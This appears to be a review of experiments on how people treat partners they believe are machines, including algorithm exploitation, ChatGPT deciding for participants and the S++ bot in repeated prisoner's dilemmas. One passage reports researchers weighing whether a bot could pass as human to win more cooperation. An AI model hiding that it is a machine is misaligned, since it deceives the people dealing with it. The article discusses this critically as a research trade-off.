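# How belief that a partner is a machine changes human cooperation, honesty and care

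## What it means to believe that a partner is a machine

People often treat a partner differently once they think it is a machine. They may share less money with it, or feel less guilt about letting it down, even when it behaves as a person would. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on this since the 1990s. The machines range from a fixed script to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can converse and choose actions in words. The results matter for whether firms should have to tell customers when they are talking to software, and for how people would treat AI systems whose interests might count morally.

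Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) studied the belief on its own in *It doesn't matter what you are!*. In their experiment, 83 people from the Los Angeles area answered three questions from an animated woman on a screen, the last about the biggest disappointment of their lives. The experimenters told half of them that the figure was a software program and the other half that it copied the head and body movements of another participant in another room. There was no other participant, and both groups met the same program with the same recorded voice, so a difference between them could only come from what they believed.

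### Belief, behaviour and what the partner really is

Outside the laboratory, what a partner is, how it behaves and what people believe it to be usually vary together, which makes ordinary comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose people cooperate less over fifty rounds with a bot (a machine that plays by a fixed rule or a learning algorithm and does not converse freely) than with one another. They may be biased against bots, or this bot may have retaliated too harshly after a single mistake, and a human who played that way would have received no more cooperation. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, raise this problem for repeated games, where the partner's strategy shapes each human decision.

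Researchers can isolate the effect of the belief by holding the partner's behaviour fixed and changing only the label. The label is the statement, true or false, that tells a participant whether the partner is human or AI. It sets the believed identity, which is what the participant thinks the partner is. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) applied a similar standard when they pooled this literature in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, including only studies in which the machine matched the task performance of its human counterpart. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) explain in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a 2019 experiment varied true and stated identity independently, which separated the effect of the machine's skill from the effect of being taken for a machine.

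Changing only a partner's label from human to machine can change several beliefs at once, including beliefs about who gets the money. A participant who keeps the cash instead of sharing it with an AI may suppose that nobody loses by it, and will usually be right if, as Bonnefon and colleagues presume, the machine's earnings go back to the research fund in most cases. They cite von Schenk and colleagues' survey of 160 experiments, in which 82% of the instructions did not explain what happened to those earnings. Bonnefon and colleagues still defend money as a measure because people seem to accept that a machine can "want" money in the sense of being programmed to get it. But someone can accept that a program is designed to score points and still think that taking the points hurts no one.

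### True labels, false labels and no label

Researchers can test the effect of this belief without deception by telling participants truthfully whether their partner is a human or a machine, and by matching the partners' behavior in advance. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used this method. The researchers first recorded how often humans cooperated when playing against each other, then set the AI player to cooperate with the same probability. Because people paired with a human sometimes had to wait for a second player, the researchers also made half of those paired with the AI wait two seconds and the other half ten.

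This works well for a game that people play once. A participant who chooses before seeing the partner's move knows only the partner's label, and one who moves second also sees a single move, which the experimenter can hold constant. It is far harder over fifty rounds or in a conversation, because a truthful experimenter has to make a real machine behave like a real person throughout.

The wording of a true label also matters. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI "is being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as humans are, which was a generous description of what was in effect a weighted coin. Participants with a human partner read that the other player was also online and reading the same instructions. A blunter description of the AI might have produced a different gap between the human and AI conditions.

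False labels avoid the matching problem because every participant meets the same partner. But they require deceiving some participants, since experimenters tell half the group that the partner is human and the other half that it is a machine. Experimenters have passed off programs as people and people as programs.

Passing a program off as a person is the more delicate of the two because codes of AI ethics typically hold that machines should never pass as human, as Bonnefon and colleagues point out. Participants also agree to take part on the basis of a false story, so the experimenter owes them the truth afterwards. Von der Pütten and colleagues fully debriefed theirs. Many experimental economics laboratories forbid deception altogether, for practical as much as moral reasons. People who have learned that experimenters lie stop believing the instructions, which spoils later studies too.

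Participants may not believe what they are told about their partner. If some of those told "human" suspect a program, the two groups' beliefs differ less than the experimenter intended, and a real effect will look smaller than it is. Experimenters can reduce this suspicion by making the partner believable under both labels, but such a partner is not typical of either a human or a machine. Von der Pütten and colleagues, for example, used a recording of a woman's voice instead of a speech synthesiser so that people told they were talking to another participant would believe it. The machine group therefore heard a "program" with a human voice.

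Some experimenters do not tell participants whether their partner is a person or a machine. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports experiments in which some participants knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, some knew that a person was, and others did not know which. The last group shows how people act when they are unsure, which is increasingly common online. It cannot isolate the effect of belief, because people who are not told still guess, and the experimenters do not assign those guesses at random. A participant may conclude that a stingy partner must be a machine, and then the stinginess explains both the guess and the participant's cold response.

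### The games

Much of the evidence comes from short games played for real money. The most common is the prisoner's dilemma, which Karpus and colleagues used with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to player A and the second to player B. In their Japanese sample, a point was worth two yen, so the top prize was about two US dollars.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 70 / 70 | 0 / 100 |
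| A defects | 100 / 0 | 30 / 30 |

Both players choose at the same time, without talking. Whatever B does, A earns 30 points more by defecting. A gets 100 instead of 70 if B cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. So if both players follow their own interest, each gets 30 points, when each could have had 70 if both had cooperated. Karpus and colleagues compare this to two drivers who meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, both get through quickly. Each is tempted to push on while the other brakes, but if both push on, both have to stop.

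This arithmetic is the same whether B is a human or a machine. In a single round, a purely selfish player defects against either, so if people cooperate more under one label than the other, something besides selfish calculation is influencing their choices.

Other games test other motives. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division, so the gift is a fairly direct measure of generosity. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing. An offer therefore reflects both generosity and fear of refusal, and a refusal shows how much money someone will give up to punish a division that seems unfair.

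In Karpus and colleagues' version of the trust game, the first player either ends the game, which gives each player 30 points, or lets the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the stag hunt, each of two players chooses between a joint venture, which earns the most if both join, and a smaller reward that is guaranteed whatever the other does. A player gains nothing by betraying a partner who joins, so the only reason to hold back is doubt about the partner. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all members. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others gave.

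Bonnefon and colleagues use the term "machine penalty" for the drop in cooperation in such games when people believe that a partner is a machine rather than a human. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* defines the penalty in terms of partners that people "assume to be machines", which rightly makes it depend on belief. The penalty is common but not universal. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), it is clearest when people play once and cannot communicate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but whether a partner was labelled human or AI did not.

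Researchers were already comparing human and computer partners in the 1990s. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment on Cooperation with People and Human-Like Computers* (Kiesler, Sproull and Waters, 1996), participants discussed the game with a person or a computer before they chose. After discussion, most proposed to cooperate. They kept their promises to a text-only computer about as well as to a person, but broke them more often with a computer that had more human features. The study is dated, since the computers of 1996 could manage only a scripted exchange, but it was early evidence that making a machine more human-like does not necessarily make people treat it better.

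### Why the label might or might not matter

Clifford Nass and colleagues developed the view known as Computers Are Social Actors. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning that a cue such as praise or a voice triggers a social habit before people consider whether it makes sense. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that this happens because human brains evolved when only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved socially, so they have no separate automatic response to machines that do. If they are right, people should treat two partners that give the same cues in the same way, even if they believe one is a person and the other a machine.

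*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the founding experiment, from 1994, in detail. A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical machine next door gave it 4.5. The first group was apparently sparing the computer's feelings, as people do when someone asks them in person, "How did I do?"

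The original study had only ten students in each condition. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found 5.7 in both rooms. She suggests that the original effect depended on novelty, but she also says that people used to cloud computing may have assumed the two machines shared data and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, cites her failed replication but still predicts that the theory will hold for LLMs, which are newer and offer far richer social cues than a desktop computer.

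The 1994 experiment does not show that people are *as* polite to a computer as to a person, because it had no human partner in it. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave everyone an identical interaction, but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. This result counts against the idea Sundar and Nass wanted to rule out, that people who are polite to a computer are really thinking of the programmer behind it. It also shows that changing only the believed source can change the response.

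Jim Blascovich's threshold model of social influence gives belief a larger role. In this model, a virtual figure influences people socially once they feel that they are in meaningful communication with someone. That feeling depends on whether they believe a human controls the figure and on how realistically it behaves. The figure needs little realism to cross the threshold if people believe it is human, but a great deal if they believe it is a program. As Zhou and colleagues note, the model also holds that belief should alter deliberate social behaviour but not quick, automatic reactions. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, later recast the model around four factors, including "communicative realism" and the level of the behaviour in question.

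Von der Pütten and colleagues designed their experiment to test these two theories against each other. Within each label group, half of the participants saw a figure that nodded as they talked, and half saw one that only blinked, breathed and shifted its posture. The threshold model predicts that the unresponsive figure labelled a program would draw the weakest social response, but it did not. Nodding had a clearer effect than the label. People spoke an average of 226 words to the figure that nodded and 119 to the one that did not. The label made a difference on one measure, with people who thought they were talking to a program reporting somewhat more feelings such as fear and shame. The main analysis covered twenty measures, so about one such result would be expected by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

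This result favours Nass's side, though it adds that more cues draw more response. But there were only about twenty people in each of the four conditions, too few to rule out a modest effect of belief. Participants also gave up nothing by talking a little longer to an animated face, whereas a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma above loses 30 points whatever the partner does. A social habit might well be enough to keep people talking but not to make them cooperate at a loss.

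A different account, mind perception, starts from what people think is going on inside the partner. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) describe two dimensions of a perceived mind. Experience is the ability to feel, and agency is the ability to act and take responsibility for one's actions. Both are matters of degree. On this account, the machine label matters because it changes how much experience and agency people see in the partner, and the damage it does should differ from game to game. They proposed that perceived experience drives altruism, which they measured with the dictator game, and that perceived agency drives trust. If so, people should give more to a machine they credit with feelings, and more readily trust one they hold responsible for its choices.

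*Playing Against the Machine* cites Chugunova and Sele's (2022) review of 138 papers, which found that people facing machines react less emotionally and think less about what their partner has in mind. It is hard to tell, however, whether seeing less mind in a partner leads people to act selfishly or results from it. Someone who has just kept all the money has a motive to decide that the partner felt nothing. Experiments that change how much mind people see in a machine before the game therefore give stronger evidence than ratings collected afterward.

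## One-shot games for money with a human or a machine

People who cooperate less with a machine than with a human may distrust the machine, or they may trust it to cooperate and take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these two explanations in nine experiments. Eight of them asked participants to predict their partner's move, because a player who defects in self-defence should expect the machine to defect, while one who defects to exploit it should expect it to cooperate. The paper defines "algorithm exploitation" as being more willing to take advantage of a machine expected to cooperate than of a human expected to do the same.

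The 1,975 participants lived in the United States and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each played one game once, for a bonus of up to $2. Nearly half of those who signed up failed a test on the rules and never played. As in their later study in Japan, the researchers told participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as earlier human players in the same role. They introduced it as "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices", and in most of the experiments they added the same generous description of its sensitivity to outcomes.

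Besides the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, participants played Chicken. In this game both players earn 70 points if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player 20, and if both defect, neither gets anything. A player who expects the partner to defect therefore does better by giving way. Karpus and colleagues found these rates in the first four experiments:

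| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected much the same of human and AI partners, with no statistically significant differences. Their behaviour differed a great deal in one role, the second mover in the trust game. Second movers decide only after the first mover has cooperated, so they have no reason to defect out of fear of betrayal. Three quarters of them shared with a human, compared with about a third with an AI.

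In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, cooperation was 13 percentage points lower with an AI than with a human. The gap remained among players who expected their partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of these players cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI, compared with 73% and 57% in Chicken. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers preregistered only the later five experiments and used one-sided tests, which could detect only a drop in cooperation with the AI. With a two-sided test, the overall gap in both games would fall just outside the usual 5% threshold. The second movers' result is so large that neither problem matters for it.

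The stag hunt tested a different explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. In this version, two players who both join the venture earn 100 points each. A player who backs out while the partner joins gets 50, and the partner gets nothing. Someone who cared most about finishing ahead of a machine would back out and accept the smaller prize. But 80% of people joined an AI, not significantly fewer than the 86% who joined a human. Among those who expected their partner to join, 98% joined a human and 91% joined an AI. The researchers attributed this gap to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

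First movers in the trust game were also as willing to cooperate with an AI as with a human, and they too had nothing to gain by exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate. People cooperated with the AI when cooperating was profitable. In their written explanations, people who had cooperated with an AI mentioned their own gain more often, and mutual benefit less often, than people who had cooperated with a human.

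The pattern also differs from ordinary prejudice against outsiders. People cooperate less with members of other groups in the same games, but earlier research attributes this to people expecting outsiders to cooperate less. Here, people expected the AI to cooperate but still kept the money.

### How much the partner's points count

A simple model gives a sense of how large the second movers' change in behaviour is. Suppose a second mover counts each of the partner's points as worth *a* points of their own. Sharing gives both players 70 points, which is worth 70 + 70*a* to the second mover. Keeping everything is worth 100, because the partner gets nothing. The second mover therefore shares if

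70 + 70*a* ≥ 100,

or in other words if *a* is at least 30/70, about 0.43.

On this model, 75% of second movers valued a human's points at least 43% as much as their own, and only 34% valued an AI's points that highly. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 41% of people would share with a human but not with an AI. These people may still have given the AI's points some weight, because a second mover who values a partner's points 40% as much as their own keeps the money, just as one who gives them no weight does.

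In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues changed how they described the AI. Half of the participants read that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and the other half read nothing about how it reasoned. Neither description led people to expect the AI to cooperate less than a human. The 422 people who played the trust game still exploited the AI. The effect was weaker among the 214 who played Chicken, which the researchers attribute partly to a general rise in caution and cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

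First movers in the trust game have a selfish reason to cooperate, since they earn 70 points instead of 30 if the partner shares. A second mover who keeps the money might reason that the AI was only trying to enrich itself. To remove this excuse, the researchers designed a game called Reciprocity, which 326 people played for stars worth 50 cents each. Player one can stop the game or pass to player two, who can then stop or pass back. Passing back cannot earn player two more than stopping would, and it risks leaving them with nothing. If player two passes back, player one either gives both players two stars or takes four and leaves player two with none.

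Most people in the role of player one made the first pass, 86% with a human partner and 91% with an AI. This makes sense only if they expected kindness in return. When they received it, 43% shared with the human and 22% with the AI. Those who took everything felt much less guilty when the partner was an AI.

The same arithmetic suggests that people shared for reasons beyond concern for their partner's earnings. Sharing is worth 2 + 2*a* stars to player one and taking everything is worth 4, so a player should share only if *a* is at least 1. It is hard to believe that 43% of people value a stranger's money as highly as their own. More likely, many felt they owed something to a person who had taken a risk for them.

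Karpus and colleagues suggest that people might feel no such debt to a machine because they see no sacrifice to repay. A person who cooperates has resisted the temptation to defect, whereas most people see software as doing what its makers built it to do. Yasseri and colleagues similarly note that people may feel less obliged to treat a cooperative machine well in return.

If that is right, advertising a machine as friendly could make matters worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that rules requiring AI systems to cooperate with every user could make exploitation the norm. It cites a simulation in which players who could adapt became less cooperative once the programmed players around them were cooperative enough.

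### The same games in Japan

All of those participants were American. In 2025 Karpus and colleagues reported results from the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar stakes. In the trust game, second movers shared with a human 66% of the time and with an AI 56% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated with humans 41% of the time and with AIs 42% of the time.

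The data are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. Across both games, among players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, so there may well be some exploitation in Japan too. There is firmer evidence that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States, though this difference was clear in the trust game and not significant in the prisoner's dilemma.

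After the game, players rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. Guilt may therefore be what keeps people in Japan from exploiting a partner. But the ratings cover only players who had exploited one, so they leave out anyone whom guilt had stopped.

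Karpus and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference in guilt. They cite earlier research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. Japanese players may also care more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who stands to lose. Comparing two countries cannot separate these explanations, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, including language and economy. The timing also differed, since the Americans played in 2019 and the Japanese in the summer of 2021, after a year of the pandemic.

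### When ChatGPT decides for a real person

In both countries nobody received the points that the AI earned, so a player could keep the money without making anyone poorer. Outside the laboratory, a machine usually acts for someone. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues, reports an experiment in which ChatGPT likewise made decisions for a real participant, who received whatever those decisions earned. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's.

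The players were in the United Kingdom, and the model was the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They played the ultimatum game, a trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a coordination game in which two players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list. When the use of AI was disclosed, each player made two decisions, one in case the partner had decided personally and one in case ChatGPT had decided for the partner.

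Behaviour worsened in all five games when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions. Cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the stag hunt. The share of people who trusted the partner with money fell from 74% to 62%. In the coordination game, the share who chose Earth, the most popular answer, fell from 69% to 60%. In the ultimatum game, the average offer fell from 4.81 to 4.53 units out of 10, and the smallest offer players would accept rose slightly.

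Players who had used ChatGPT before reacted much as the others did. Some participants personalised ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and it then made decisions in the role of a person with those preferences. Their partners still responded less favourably to its decisions than to a human's.

Some of this caution made sense, because in the trust game ChatGPT often handed over money but returned little when others trusted it. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so players who held back in the stag hunt for fear that it would not join earned less than they would have by cooperating.

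Dvorak and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them. Their partners knew this was possible but not whether it had happened. Participants delegated 41% of their decisions, and most expected others to delegate. Players who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding treated their partner like a known human. On a combined index of choices that raise earnings, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for players facing a human and 0.65 for players facing ChatGPT.

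Players who were unsure whether their partner was a human or ChatGPT did not simply average the way they treated each. Perhaps they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt, since treating a possible machine badly risks treating a person badly. The design may also have contributed, because players who knew about the AI decided for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which draws attention to the difference and may exaggerate it. Players who were unsure made only one decision.

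People could not easily tell from a partner's choices whether the partner was a human or a machine. The 647 raters saw pairs of decisions, one from a human and one from ChatGPT, and could earn a bonus for spotting the AI's. They beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, with 56% correct, and did worse than chance in the coordination game. When they could also read the written reasons for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be technical and refer to expected payoffs, while people used plain language. The result applies to an early chatbot, and raters might do worse with reasons written by later models.

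### Why the two sets of experiments disagree about trust

Dvorak and colleagues suggest that a general lack of trust explains their results, which seems to contradict the finding that Americans expected as much cooperation from an AI as from a human. Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured expectations. Karpus and colleagues asked players directly what their partner would do. Dvorak's team inferred expectations from players' choices and supported this with a questionnaire, in which people rated AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4).

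Sample size also helps explain why the two studies' results differ. The gap in the stag hunt was six points in both. The American experiment had about 100 players facing each kind of partner, so it could easily miss a real gap of that size. The British experiment, in which more than 1,900 people made both decisions, was far more likely to detect it.

The trust game results are harder to reconcile. American first movers trusted the AI slightly more often than a human, while British ones trusted ChatGPT 12 points less, and this contrast is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The flattering description of the AI in the American study might have raised expectations, but people who read nothing about its reasoning did not expect less of it. The Americans also played before ChatGPT existed, against an abstract "AI" with no reputation. Asking people for direct predictions about a named chatbot in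 both kinds of design would help to explain the difference, but nobody has done this yet. Expectations can also change once players talk. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people who had dealt with fair LLM agents gave higher estimates of how much others cooperated than people in human pairs did.

Another possibility is that people hold machines to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked participants how socially appropriate various decisions were, and paid a bonus for giving the most common answer so that participants would report the shared norm and not just their own taste. In one experiment, Britons rated 11 ways that a person, or an LLM acting on a person's behalf, could split £10 in the dictator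 game.

Participants judged the LLM's splits less appropriate than the same splits made by a human. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an LLM's offer in the ultimatum game, which fits the slightly higher demands that British players made of ChatGPT. But they did not object more when a machine rejected an offer than when a person did. These norms concern how machines may treat people, so they do little to explain why a second mover keeps the money after benefiting from an AI's trust.

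### Who receives the machine's winnings

In the British trust game, players whom ChatGPT had trusted returned an average of 2.35 units out of 6, about 8% less than the 2.55 returned when a human had trusted them. Among American second movers, the share who reciprocated fell by more than half when the partner was a machine. The games differ in several ways, one of which is that a real person received ChatGPT's earnings in the British game.

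von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested how much this matters. They had 899 Americans make 30 choices each between a selfish and a more generous split of money. Some played a dictator game, and others decided after a first mover had either helped or hurt them by leaving the choice to them. The partner was either a human or a machine trained to imitate human players, and the researchers varied what they told people about the machine's earnings.

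| Partner and recipient of the money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Human | 30% |
| Machine, and another participant gets the money | 24% |
| Machine, and its programmer gets the money | 24% |
| Machine, no information about the money | 14% |
| Machine, which keeps the money itself | 13% |
| Machine, and nobody gets the money | 9% |

People who played with a machine and didn't know who would get its earnings were about half as generous as people with a human partner. Telling them that another participant would get the money closed nearly two thirds of that gap. In the dictator game alone, it almost doubled sharing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. So a large part of people's apparent indifference to machines comes from believing that a selfish choice hurts nobody. Some of the gap remained even when a person stood to gain, which suggests that simply putting a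 machine between giver and receiver makes people a little less generous.

Von Schenk and colleagues estimated how much weight players put on their partner's earnings when they were ahead, with the weights on the two players' earnings adding up to one. On that scale, the threshold of 0.43 from the earlier example becomes 0.30, because 0.30 is 43% of 0.70. The average weight for a human partner was 0.35, so taking all 100 points in the trust game would be worth only 65 to the second mover, less than the 70 from sharing. For a machine partner whose earnings went to a human, the weight was about 0.25, so taking everything would be worth 75. When players knew nothing about the recipient, or knew that there was no human recipient, the weight was close to zero and taking everything would be worth nearly the full 100.

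The average player in this model would share with a human but keep the money when playing with an AI whose earnings nobody had explained, as most American second movers did. Players varied a lot, though, and a third of those second movers shared with the AI. The averages also exclude gratitude, which the researchers estimated separately. Kindness from a human partner raised the weight by another 0.13, while kindness from a machine had no such effect unless a person received its earnings.

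When the instructions did not say who received the machine's earnings, players tended to believe what suited them. After playing, 42% of them thought that nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues gave the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18% of them thought so. Of these non-players, 21% guessed that the experimenter kept the money, compared with 4% of the players. Most of the experiments that the team surveyed leave participants free to assume that nobody receives the machine's earnings, so they probably underestimate how much people would give to a machine that earns money for someone.

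Telling players who receives an AI's earnings may not stop them from exploiting it if the recipient is remote. American second movers in the trust game still exploited the AI when they knew that its earnings went to an institution. They may have seen an institution as less deserving than another participant or a programmer, or doubted that a few cents would matter to it.

### Whether the machine can feel

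People may hesitate to take money from a machine that seems to have feelings, even when no person receives the money. Oudah and colleagues tested their proposal that perceived experience drives generosity and perceived agency drives trust. In one experiment, 730 Americans played a dictator game and a trust game with six robots, shown as faces ranging from plainly mechanical to almost human. Participants gave more to the robots they later rated as more able to feel, and entrusted more money to those they rated as more able to plan and take responsibility. Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in average gifts between the six faces, and perceived agency for 65% of the variation in average trust.

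Those percentages are based on only six faces, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The faces may also have differed in attractiveness, and participants rated them only after the game. A further experiment with 150 people avoided these problems by keeping the picture the same and telling participants beforehand whether the robot could feel pain, and whether it could plan actions and control itself. Participants gave more money to robots described as able to feel, and entrusted more to robots described as able to plan. Each effect held whether or not the robot was said to have the other ability.

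This fits the American trust game well. A first mover has to judge whether the partner will reciprocate, which depends on agency, while a second mover's decision is closer to a gift. People usually credit machines with some agency and almost no experience, so they should trust an AI readily as first movers and share little with it as second movers. It fits the British results less well, because British players trusted ChatGPT less to begin with. It fits the greater guilt in Japan if Japanese players more often believe that machines can feel.

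People who read that a robot can feel pain may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and give a little more to oblige, which is easy when the stakes are small. Oudah and colleagues also used only robot partners, so their experiments show that people treat a machine better when they think it can feel, but not how much that belief would narrow the gap between how people treat machines and how they treat humans.

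## Repeated games, groups and partners that can talk

A player who meets a machine once has to guess how it will behave, but over many rounds the player can find out. A prejudice against machines ought therefore to fade if the machine proves a good partner. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Each of 698 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner.

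About half of the participants played with a human and half with a bot. In each half, the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and told others the opposite. 170 people played with a human and knew it, 180 played with a human they thought was a bot, 188 played with a bot and knew it, and 160 played with a bot they thought was a human.

### How the bot chose its moves

The bot ran an algorithm called S++, which Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) describe in *Cooperating with machines*. They compared 25 algorithms for repeated games, and only S++ was among the best on all six measures. It also settles on a way to play within a few rounds, which matters with human partners because they will not play thousands of rounds.

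Before the game, S++ computes a set of strategies from the payoffs, and during the game it switches among them according to how much it is earning. Several are "trigger strategies". Each offers a pattern of play, such as both players cooperating in every round, and keeps to it as long as the partner does. If the partner deviates, the strategy punishes until the partner has lost more than it gained by deviating, then returns to the original offer.

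Suppose each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. A partner who defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, and the bot responds by defecting. If the partner keeps defecting, the second round brings 1 point, for a total of 6, the same as for two rounds of cooperation. The bot therefore defects once more, which leaves the partner with 7 points after three rounds instead of 9, and then goes back to cooperating.

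To choose among its strategies, S++ uses a number called the aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that could plausibly earn that much. Every few rounds it moves the level part of the way towards what it has actually earned:

new level = *w* × old level + (1 − *w*) × recent average payoff,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. The level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. If *w* were 0.9 and the bot had been earning 1 point per round, the level would fall to 2.8. As it falls, poorer outcomes become good enough, and S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

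### What the bot label cost

Averaged over both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. The difference grew during the game, because cooperation between humans declined while the bots kept it roughly constant.

People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot. They cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a real human. When the bot was correctly labelled, they cooperated with it less than with a human for much of the game. By the end the two rates were level, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen.

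The label made no clear difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether the partner had cooperated or defected up to then. The first-round estimate was in the same direction but imprecise, so people may have been prejudiced against bots from the start, rather than beginning with an open mind and then judging bots more harshly.

The later rounds are harder to interpret because S++ adapts to its partner. Bots that were truthfully labelled met more defection, so their aspiration levels fell further and they became less likely to seek mutual cooperation. A participant's slight reluctance at the start could therefore have made the bot less cooperative, and the bot's behaviour would then have seemed to confirm that reluctance. The same can happen between two people when one believes the other is a bot. The ten points therefore include people's unwillingness to cooperate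 with a bot as well as the partner's reaction to that unwillingness.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and that data suggested people were better off treating it as if it were human. People who cooperated more with bots did tend to earn more, but those given this advice behaved much like people who knew they were playing with a bot and had received no advice.

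The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. A bot that discloses that it is a machine loses the benefit of being good at cooperation, and a designer could recover that benefit by letting it pass as human. People would have to agree to this in advance as a general policy, because a bot that asked each user for permission would reveal that it is a machine. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so the jury cannot see who is playing. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because the screen makes hiring fairer as well as better, whereas hiding that a partner is a machine may fail to respect the people who deal with it.

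The trade-off may not appear everywhere. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might find it easier to give negative feedback to a known bot, because they would not worry about embarrassing anyone. The trade-off would also matter less if people cooperated fully, under some conditions, with a partner they know is a machine. Several later experiments looked for such conditions.

### Rewards and fines

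*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, tested whether people treat machines better when players can reward or punish each other. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with the common pool multiplied by 1.6. The researchers told players in some groups that their three partners were machines. Every player was in fact human, so bad play by real machines could not have lowered cooperation.

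| What players could do after each round | How much less they gave to supposed machines (95% confidence interval, in tokens) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and pay to do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions to both supposed humans and supposed machines, but people still gave less to supposed machines. When both tools were available, this gap disappeared. Compared with groups that had only one tool, groups with both gave 1.8 tokens more to supposed machines and 1 token less to supposed humans. The drop in giving to supposed humans accounts for more than a third of the narrowing, though it could be due to chance.

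Fining a machine may make sense to people. They accept that a program can be built to seek money, and *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023) found that they also expect bots to act as if they wanted to avoid sanctions.

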